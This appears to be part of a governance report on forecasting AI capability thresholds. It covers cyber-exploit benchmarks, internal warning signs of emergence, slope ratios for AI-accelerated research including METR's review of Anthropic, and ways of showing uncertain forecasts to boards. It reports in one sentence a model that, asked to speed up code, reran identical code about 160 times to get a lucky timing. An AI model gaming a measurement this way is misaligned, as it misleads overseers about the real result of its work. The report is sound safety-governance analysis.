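Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide, because it covers the stronger version and includes harder tests. But two of the tests that contributed most to the estimate, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were not available when Anthropic announced the model. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do. The model later succeeded at 157 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. A director looking only at the public tests available in April could reasonably have concluded that progress was on trend.

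Epoch AI also separates exploiting flaws from finding them, and is much less sure that Mythos Preview made a leap in finding them. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to such searches, so heavier spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Directors would not see the difference between the two skills if a report combined them in a single line labelled "cyber".

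A jump of seven months can leave a company with a fixed mitigation time too little time to prepare. The invented company from earlier sections had a lead time of 9.4 months and needed six months to prepare. If its next model arrived seven months ahead of trend, only 2.4 months would remain. A jump of three months would leave 6.4 months, which is just enough, and a jump of 13 months would put the model past the threshold on arrival.

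### Predicting a jump from smaller models

Fine-tuning is one way to anticipate a jump. A small model that fails at a task when shown a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on that task, and the more fine-tuning it gets, the less capable it needs to be at the start. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on different amounts of data and measured how capable a model had to be to start succeeding with each amount. They fitted a curve to the results and extended it to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate how capable a model must be to succeed from a few examples alone.

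Barez and colleagues report that the method could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the growth rate in Anthropic's 2024 calculation, 4.2-fold a year, training compute takes almost a year to increase fourfold, or about seven months if better algorithms count as extra compute. That much warning would be useful, but a company applying the method to cyberattacks or biology would have to train small models on the dangerous task itself, then protect both the models and the data.

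### An alarm inside the model

Another approach is to look for changes inside a model before they affect its behaviour. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on a simple ability called induction. A model with this ability predicts "C" when it has read "A B C" and then sees "A B" again. Earlier research had shown that before the ability appears, the model forms a component that attends to the previous word. Howe set an alarm to go off when the strength of that component passes a fixed level.

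Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe used half the models to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and induction fell within the range for all 15 others. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was also right for 19 of 20 new models in two changed set-ups.

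To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the alarm never went off. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the warning component was useful for something else, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Changing the alarm to also require a simultaneous early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

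The appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms on the 33 models that could not learn the ability. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, based on the Wilson interval.

Halving either the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. So Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. The new rule was right for all five models in a further test.

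The method of testing an alarm carries over to large models better than the alarm itself. Howe's models had at most two layers. The same order of events appeared in public models with up to about a billion parameters, but researchers could not use those models to test whether the alarm would predict timing in an individual run. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which internal component to watch. A frontier company also trains each large model only once, so it has no comparable models without the ability to use for counting false alarms. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers usually identify the sign after the ability has formed and then look for it in saved checkpoints.

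Even an alarm that worked at full scale might give little notice. If the ratio held and a dangerous ability appeared at the end of a four-month training run, the alarm would come about 19 days earlier. The company could pause the run in that time, but it couldn't complete six months of work on safeguards.

Anthropic did get a cruder warning from Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. Anthropic does not describe those signs as specific to cyberattack.

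### Which jumps defeat a trend?

Some of the jumps on a board's chart come from wide gaps between the models tested. In the ten-step example, a company that finishes a model every quarter might report success rates of 11%, 20%, 35% and 60%. A company that trains only the first and last of those models would report 11% and then 60%, although the underlying progress is identical. Some of the evidence for emergence has gaps of this kind. PaLM's jump in Word in Context occurred between a version with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion. The larger version used about ten times as much compute, so the improvement between them could have been gradual or abrupt.

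Testing smaller versions of a model, and checkpoints saved during training, fills in these gaps. Such testing also helps when evaluations are months apart, because a model can improve greatly between versions, as Mythos Preview did.

New training methods are harder to account for, since old scores contain no information about a method that nobody had used yet. The general index has risen much faster since reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's above-trend general results to advances by its human researchers. Small trials of a new technique can also be misleading, because some techniques help only large models. Wei and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasoning brought no benefit in models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters.

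A different measure is therefore enough when a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, a saturated test or widely spaced results, but not when a new method gets models past a step they had always failed, as seems to have happened with the browser sandbox. The company's researchers will usually know that they have changed the method, and can tell directors before training starts that the old trend may not hold. They are unlikely to know how large the effect will be until they test a checkpoint on that step, so the test should be ready before the run begins.

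## Can a change in the pace of progress serve as the alarm?

The forecasts described so far use the slope of a trend to estimate a date. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is instead based on the slope itself. The company is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If such a loop starts, AI development should speed up, and a company that tracks the pace of progress might notice before any single test result looks alarming.

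### A threshold defined by pace

Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model could meet the threshold by replacing Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. That threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to faster growth in computing power.

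A ratio of two slopes avoids some of the problems with other thresholds. Nobody has to decide which score is dangerous, and the arbitrary units of a capability index cancel out. A constant elicitation gap also cancels out, though better elicitation would still steepen the slope.

Anthropic treats the overall pace of progress as a screening test. If progress hasn't sped up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating it. If it has, staff must find out why, since extra researchers, better tools or more computing power could also be responsible. The first inference could be wrong, because if a chip shortage slowed the company down while AI made up the lost ground, the trend line would stay straight.

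### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the measurement in its April system card for Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory to put models and benchmarks on one scale, and added its own benchmarks. The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so scores on the resulting index, the Anthropic ECI, are not comparable with public ECI scores.

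To measure the trend, the company used only its own models that had set a new company record, each in its best configuration. It fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

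That range shows the effect of moving the breakpoint and is not a confidence interval. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty in each model's score separately, by recalculating the index 100 times on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval for Mythos Preview was wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Dropping benchmarks at random can't correct for a set that favours one kind of skill, and Anthropic said the choice of benchmarks was its greatest uncertainty. The slope ratio was relatively stable when staff removed whole families of benchmarks or groups of models, but the size of the bend varied significantly across all the changes they tried.

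An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters. A company finishes a model every three months, and each scores 3.5 points higher than the last, or 14 points a year. Then the newest model scores 9 points higher than the one before it. The table shows the slope after the breakpoint if the company draws a straight line from the breakpoint to the newest model.

| Breakpoint | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
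|---|---|---|
| One model before the newest | 36 | 2.6 |
| Two models before | 25 | 1.8 |
| Three models before | 21 | 1.5 |

All three ratios come from a single unusual model. If the next seven models each gain the usual 3.5 points, the ratio measured from the first breakpoint will fall to 1.2 within two years, whereas it will stay at about 2 if the pace has doubled. In April, Anthropic had no later models to distinguish these cases, and said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

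### How soon can a slope reveal a doubling?

Random scatter in the scores delays the alarm further. Suppose the company knows its old slope of 14 points a year exactly, scores scatter around the line by about 2 points, and the alarm goes off when the new slope exceeds 21 points a year, halfway between the old slope and double that slope.

| Models on the new line | Time covered | Chance of a false alarm |
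|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 27% |
| 3 | 6 months | 11% |
| 4 | 9 months | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12 months | 0.3% |

The chance of missing a real doubling is the same in each row, because 21 is midway between 14 and 28. A company that wants both chances below 5% therefore has to wait about nine months. If the pace has doubled, its models gain 21 points in that time instead of 10.5, so they are nine months ahead of the old schedule by the time the alarm is reliable.

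Anthropic also ran a check that other companies could copy. It recalculated the index for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. If many had, directors would have good reason to discount the latest apparent break.

### Anthropic's reasons for not raising the alarm

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main evidence was that, in everyday use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months' work on the software around it. The card also describes failures of judgement. When asked to make some code run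 faster, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that the bend did not show a doubling caused by AI. The one it called its most direct evidence, and the hardest to substantiate in public, came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. People may underrate help from a tool they use all day, but METR, which later had access to much of the company's data, also judged that other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

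Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help its developers had from earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns how much the new model will help in building its successors. Anthropic is right, but this is also a reason not to use the slope as an early alarm. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, and its effect on research could appear in the index only after they had built other models with its help. The July wording includes progress that Anthropic expects, so the company can act on a forecast instead of waiting for those models' scores.

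Anthropic also said that contributions by the model that were first reported as major had proved smaller on inspection. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because AI can speed up a company by shortening thousands of routine jobs, without making any major discovery. Anthropic also acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up the positive claims.

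### From faster researchers to faster progress

The remaining reason was that faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. Technical staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold on average. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, and that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Cotra's argument uses similar steps but reaches a much lower requirement. Her version can be written as:

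pace = (1 − s) + s × u^e

The pace of progress is measured relative to normal. The share of normal progress that comes from better methods is s, and the rest comes from larger training runs. The factor by which AI speeds up researchers is u, and e measures how strongly the discovery of better methods depends on their labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so e is 0.5. Her figures imply that s is between a half and two thirds. With the same values of s, Anthropic's estimate implies that e is only 0.25 to 0.3.

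| Researchers' speed | Pace with Cotra's e | Pace with the e implied by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 times normal | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 times normal | 3.7 to 4.5 | 2.0 |

At a fourfold gain, both versions support Anthropic's April conclusion. Cotra says that by November, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. That is enough to double the pace of progress under her assumptions, but not under Anthropic's. The table also leaves out her point that new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Allowing for this, she thinks sustaining a doubled pace for several months may take about a tenfold gain.

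The gain in researchers' output from AI is hard to measure. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, then under standard economic models coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his modelling.

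### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Readers of the public version learned only that the company was below its threshold, not how close it was.

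*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the later estimates. The speed-up was given as 1.5 or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and newer unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. The Opus 5.5 figure is a lower bound, so it does not mean that progress had slowed since August.

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though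 Anthropic supplied free tokens.

Most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a skewed bell curve, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%.

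Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than the noise did. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

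METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the normal pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether AI must cause the whole doubling or only be a plausible cause of it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

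Outsiders can't check the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that the redactions affected the support for those conclusions. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Directors can ask to see that evidence, so they are better placed than the public to judge METR's 80% figure.

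### A one-off jump, or a late arrival?

Several commentators think the public evidence fits other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of slope, but this alternative includes some acceleration, though less than a doubling.

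Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. A director who sees a chart of only released models may therefore miss an acceleration that the company's own data would show.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, offers a different explanation. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up by about a factor of 2 in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup might be the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving later. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup.

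This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but the reasons for that view are redacted. A one-off gain from a training method should leave the trend line steeper but steady, while a feedback loop in which AI speeds up progress could make it steepen further.

Combining data from several companies can also create a bend in the trend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company sped up. An index that tracks the leading company can bend in the same way when a different company takes the lead. A company therefore needs a slope for its own models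 to apply this threshold.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In November, Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that it might soon meet the threshold, and within days it stated in them that it had. Between those two statements, on November 6, Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, Anthropic did not treat that model as having met it.

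Mowshowitz agreed with that card on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to its decision on automated research. METR had estimated a factor of 1.9 only days before. Mowshowitz says that, in general, staff make these judgements by collecting a lot of data and then deciding by feel.

Part of the disagreement arises because pace is measured across a whole company, while a system card describes a single model. Anthropic could be progressing at double speed because of several models and many small tools, none of which would cause the doubling alone. Anthropic's duty to commission a full external review depends on a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, so a finding about the company as a whole might not trigger it. Directors could ask management to state in writing whether it would.

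The speed of the change surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the pace keeps rising, lead times will shrink further. Doubling the pace to 28 points a year cut the invented company's lead time to 4.7 months. If the pace then kept doubling every six months, the lead time would be 3.8 months.

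### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different measure of pace on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. He released OpenAI's own record even though it shows competitors where the company stands.

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that the models did not see in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the published losses, leaving out one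 internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Going from 0.76 to OpenAI's stated range would take about five to six months at the recent rate and about three to four years at the old rate.

The ratio of 7.1 depends heavily on the earlier period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out no more than about a year apart. At the rate of the earlier trend line, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The recent rate is at most about twice as fast as the rate between those two models. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest *sustained* earlier rate, which is a stricter comparison than an average, but someone still has to decide how long a fast period must last to count, and the time between two models is probably too short.

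Loss has practical advantages as an alarm. Staff can measure it during training, and it doesn't depend on how well testers set up an agent. It also doesn't fall when a model reasons at length before answering, so the reasoning methods nostalgebraist describes can't easily explain the bend in OpenAI's record. But loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and it can't show on its own whether AI, human researchers or more computing power caused the faster fall.

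*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for deciding how fast the industry should go. But he preferred it to training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Did the pace of progress lead to the slowdowns?

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR was studying the company at the time. According to Brinsa, Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Brinsa's account connects the call with the acceleration, but not with a particular slope ratio. Pachocki links a measure to a slowdown more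 directly, as he hopes that shared loss figures will provide a scientific basis for "future pacing efforts".

The companies cited concerns about safeguards when explaining their actual pauses. OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and Anthropic paused general releases in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

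A board that wants the pace of progress to trigger such a decision has to choose the rule beforehand. For example, it could order an investigation of the causes when the slope ratio passes 1.5 on at least six months of models, including unreleased ones, with the baseline period fixed in advance. With as much scatter as in the earlier example, this rule would give a false alarm about one time in nine, but an unnecessary investigation would do far less harm than an unnecessary pause.

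## How should an uncertain capability forecast be shown to directors?

After reading a capability forecast, a director should be able to say how close the company is to a threshold, how sure the forecasters are, what would change their view, and what decision they want from the board. Researchers have tested ways of presenting uncertain numbers in official statistics, climate science, hurricane warnings and central banking. Most of their subjects were members of the public, but the results still help in choosing words and charts for a board.

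### Ranges, caveats and probability words

Staff may fear that admitting uncertainty will make directors trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a short text containing a figure from an official report, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

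Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 when the figure appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat by 0.55. On the BBC site, a range around the unemployment rate made readers see the rate as less certain, but did not measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also advises against replacing a range with a general remark that uncertainty exists.

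Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make people in these experiments see it as uncertain, so "an estimated nine months" would be a poor warning. Doubling the width of the range made no difference either, perhaps because people had nothing to compare it with. A director who reads that the lead time is between 5.9 and 15.6 months therefore needs the mitigation time next to it. The experiments used facts about the present, and directors may react differently to forecasts.

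Readers can also misjudge the probability that a word such as "likely" is meant to convey. In reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. According to Fordham University, the psychologist David Budescu asked 223 volunteers to interpret 13 sentences from the reports, and they usually took the terms to mean something less extreme. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

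They also tested a remedy. One group read the sentences with a separate table of definitions, while the other saw the number inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016) reports that the second format brought readers' interpretations significantly closer to the official meanings. Even so, only 40% of people who saw the figures gave percentages that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu suspected that some readers had let their own views about the climate affect their answers.

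If directors make the same mistake, they will read "very likely within six months" as less urgent than the writers meant. In Anthropic's warning to investors, "may imminently meet" could have meant a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center draws a storm's expected track inside a cone that widens with time. *The Hurricane Cone of Confusion* explains that the cone covers where the storm's centre should be about two thirds of the time. The storm itself extends well beyond its centre, which is outside the cone about one time in three.

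Many people misread the cone used in hurricane forecasts. A *Final Literature Review Summary Report* describes viewers who feel safe because they live just outside it, and others who believe that everyone inside will certainly be hit. Some think the widening shape shows the storm growing larger or stronger. *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, an experiment that compared five ways of drawing a hurricane forecast, notes that non-experts often ignore or misunderstand uncertainty in graphics. The cone's map also includes warnings, wind speeds and a long legend. After a survey of how people understood the cone, researchers at the University of Miami (2022) called for rethinking the graphic and testing any new version in real-world settings.

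Directors can misread a capability forecast drawn as a widening band in the same ways. They may treat the early edge, 5.9 months for the invented company, as the earliest possible date. Even if every assumption behind a 90% range is right, there is a one-in-20 chance that capability will reach the threshold sooner. With a two-thirds range like the hurricane cone's, the chance would be about one in six. Directors may also think that the widening band means faster progress, when it only means that the forecast is less certain for later dates. A label on the chart can prevent both mistakes by stating the chance of an earlier arrival and explaining why the band widens.

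### The Bank of England's fan charts

According to the Bank of England's *The Inflation Report projections*, the Bank has published its inflation forecast as a probability distribution in a *fan chart* since February 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the latest data, with the darkest shading around the most likely path.

After the Bank of England, like many other central banks, failed to foresee the lasting rise in inflation of the early 2020s, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report advised that the Bank's fan charts "should be eliminated" (City AM, *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*). He thought that they had weak conceptual foundations (Climate Econometrics, *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*) and that the public paid them little attention (Robinson, *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift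 To Scenario Analysis*). He wanted the Bank to make more use of scenarios, which are forecasts based on different assumptions from the central one. A scenario can show why inflation might differ from the central forecast, not only by how much, as the shaded band of a fan chart does.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Economists who responded to the review had mixed feelings about losing the fan charts, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank decided in October 2025 to keep them "for now". Past forecast errors would determine the width of the bands. The rate-setting committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting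 the bands by judgement, and would add scenarios where appropriate.

In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* contained three scenarios and no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, argues that scenarios can't replace a central forecast because they don't give the probability of each outcome. He says scenarios A and B were reasonably central, while C assumed energy prices at about the 95th percentile, so a reader who gave all three equal weight would have greatly overestimated the chance of C. He adds that people may wrongly assume the middle of three scenarios is the most likely.

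Former committee members defended the Bank of England's use of scenarios as suited to very uncertain times in Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. By July the Bank had nevertheless restored a central projection, with two scenarios beside it, and it used the same arrangement in November.

### Four formats for a capability forecast

The invented company's standard test gives a lead time of 9.4 months, with a 90% range of 5.9 to 15.6 months. The company needs six months to prepare. The table shows the forecast in four formats.

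| Format | What directors would see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | A line that reaches the threshold in 9.4 months, inside a band whose upper edge reaches it in 5.9 | The chance that the trend itself breaks |
| Scenario lines | 9.4 months on the current trend, 6.0 if the tests miss 4 points of ability, 3.0 if the pace also doubles | How likely each line is |
| Probability statement | A 5% chance within six months | How fast the chance rises afterwards (it is 43% within nine months) |
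| Red, amber, green | Amber, meaning a lead time of 6 to 12 months | Movement within a colour |

The fan chart has the best experimental support. *Anchors aweigh*, by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, tested six ways of presenting an inflation forecast on 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, who rated each on a seven-point scale for ease of understanding. A single line without a band was easiest, scoring 4.9 with the public and 6.2 with experts. But half the public participants thought the line showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Fan charts came second for ease, at 4.1 and 5.8, and did best overall at conveying both the forecast and its uncertainty. A speedometer-style dial with coloured bands scored only 3.3 and 3.4.

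McMahon and colleagues gave 1,600 people either a single line or a fan chart, showed them that the forecast had been wrong, and gave them a new one. The single line had slightly more influence on people's expectations at first. After a large miss, expectations moved sharply away from the forecast, but less so among people who had seen the fan chart. A company that reports forecasts every quarter will sometimes be wrong too, and a fan chart may help directors keep using its forecasts after a miss.

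The Bank can base its bands on three decades of forecasts, whereas an AI company may have only five or eight models, and none of them can show how far a new training method will push the next model above the trend. Scenarios suit this risk because staff can describe the new method and its possible effect. McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, so the case for using them rests on the Bank's experience and on argument. In the table's example, a director who assumes that the middle line is the most likely will remember six months, although the forecasters may think 9.4 months more probable. Writing a rough probability beside each line would make this mistake less likely.

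A forecast such as "a 20% chance of reaching the threshold within six months" is easy to remember and to score afterwards, but it fits two very different situations. Capability may be rising steadily, so that the company will probably reach the threshold soon after the six months end. Or there may be a 20% chance that the next model makes a sudden jump, with the threshold otherwise years away. In the first case, the company would need to work on every safeguard, while in the second it would mainly need to test the next model early. Giving directors the chance at six, nine and twelve months would distinguish the two cases.

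Colours lose the most information. If amber covers lead times from 6 to 12 months, the rating could stay amber while the lead time fell from 11.9 months to 6.1, then turn red when almost no slack remained. A colour can still be useful if the board has attached an action to it, such as starting work on safeguards at red, and if the lead time appears next to it.

A fan chart showing ordinary forecast errors, together with one or two scenarios for a break in the trend, covers more than any single format. The Bank's recent reports have a similar structure.

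### A one-page board paper

No frontier AI company appears to have published a template for this kind of paper. The example here combines the research above with the methods from earlier sections, and uses the invented company's figures.

The top half of the page is a chart. Five dots show the results, one for each model, so directors can see how few there are and how closely they follow the trend line. A fan showing the forecast range extends the trend line to a horizontal line at the threshold of 171. A vertical dashed line marks a break in the series, and a separate marker shows the newest model's estimated ability with better elicitation. The bottom half is a table.

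| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Start the six-month safeguards programme now, or wait for next quarter's model |
| Results over the past year | 146, 149, 154, 156 and 160 on the standard test, a rise of 14 points a year |
| Series break | Staff corrected the grader before the third test and rescored the first two models |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | The newest model scores 164 with the best methods; staff add 3 points for methods nobody has found yet |
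| Lead time from the standard score | 9.4 months (90% range 5.9 to 15.6) |
| Lead time with better elicitation | 3.4 months (90% range 0.6 to 7.2) |
| Mitigation time | 6 months |
| Last quarter's forecast and outcome | Standard test: forecast 160, result 160. Best methods: forecast 161, result 164 |
| What would change the forecast | A standard score above 167 next quarter, when the trend predicts 163.5, or a new training method |
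| Dissenting view | The head of evaluations thinks the 3.4-month figure is too short, because the company set its threshold using the standard test |

One lead time is longer than the mitigation time and the other is shorter, so averaging them to about six months would hide the dispute that directors have to resolve. Directors could ask the dissenter what evidence would settle it. One possibility is to use the best methods to retest the models that the company used to set the threshold. If their scores rise by as much as the newest model's did, the dissenter is probably right.

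Last quarter's results give directors another reason to look at elicitation. The forecast was exactly right for the standard test but 3 points too low for the best elicitation methods. A paper that reported only the standard test result would make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

In his review for the Bank of England, Bernanke also points out that policymakers can't choose a policy from a single forecast, because they need to compare the likely effects of the alternatives. The invented company can put this comparison on the page by estimating, for each option, the chance that a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

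| Option | From the standard score | With better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Start the safeguards now | 5% | 88% |
| Start in three months | 43% | 98% |
| Start now and halt capability work for three months | Under 1% | 41% |

These figures assume typical errors of 2 points in the level and 3 points a year in the slope, as in the first simulation of lead times. Unlike the fan chart, they show directors how the company's choice affects its chance of being late under each estimate. If the standard score is the right guide, waiting a quarter makes the safeguards far more likely to be late. If the other estimate is right, the safeguards will probably be late even if work starts today, and only a pause makes much difference.

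### Will directors look past the central line?

Critics of this approach may say that directors will remember one date and forget the range, or will accept whatever the experts recommend. The results for single-line forecasts support the first worry, since so many people took a precise line to mean that the forecast was certain.

It seems better to keep the line and help directors get used to the band than to remove the line. Taylor warns that if a central bank gives no central view, others will supply one, and directors without a central date would probably supply their own. In the experiment with 1,600 people, participants consistently underestimated how uncertain inflation forecasts were. Fan charts gave them a more realistic idea, and the improvement lasted. It was greater when the bands covered 90% of outcomes instead of 70%. A board that sees the same chart every quarter, with past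 misses marked, may learn in a similar way.

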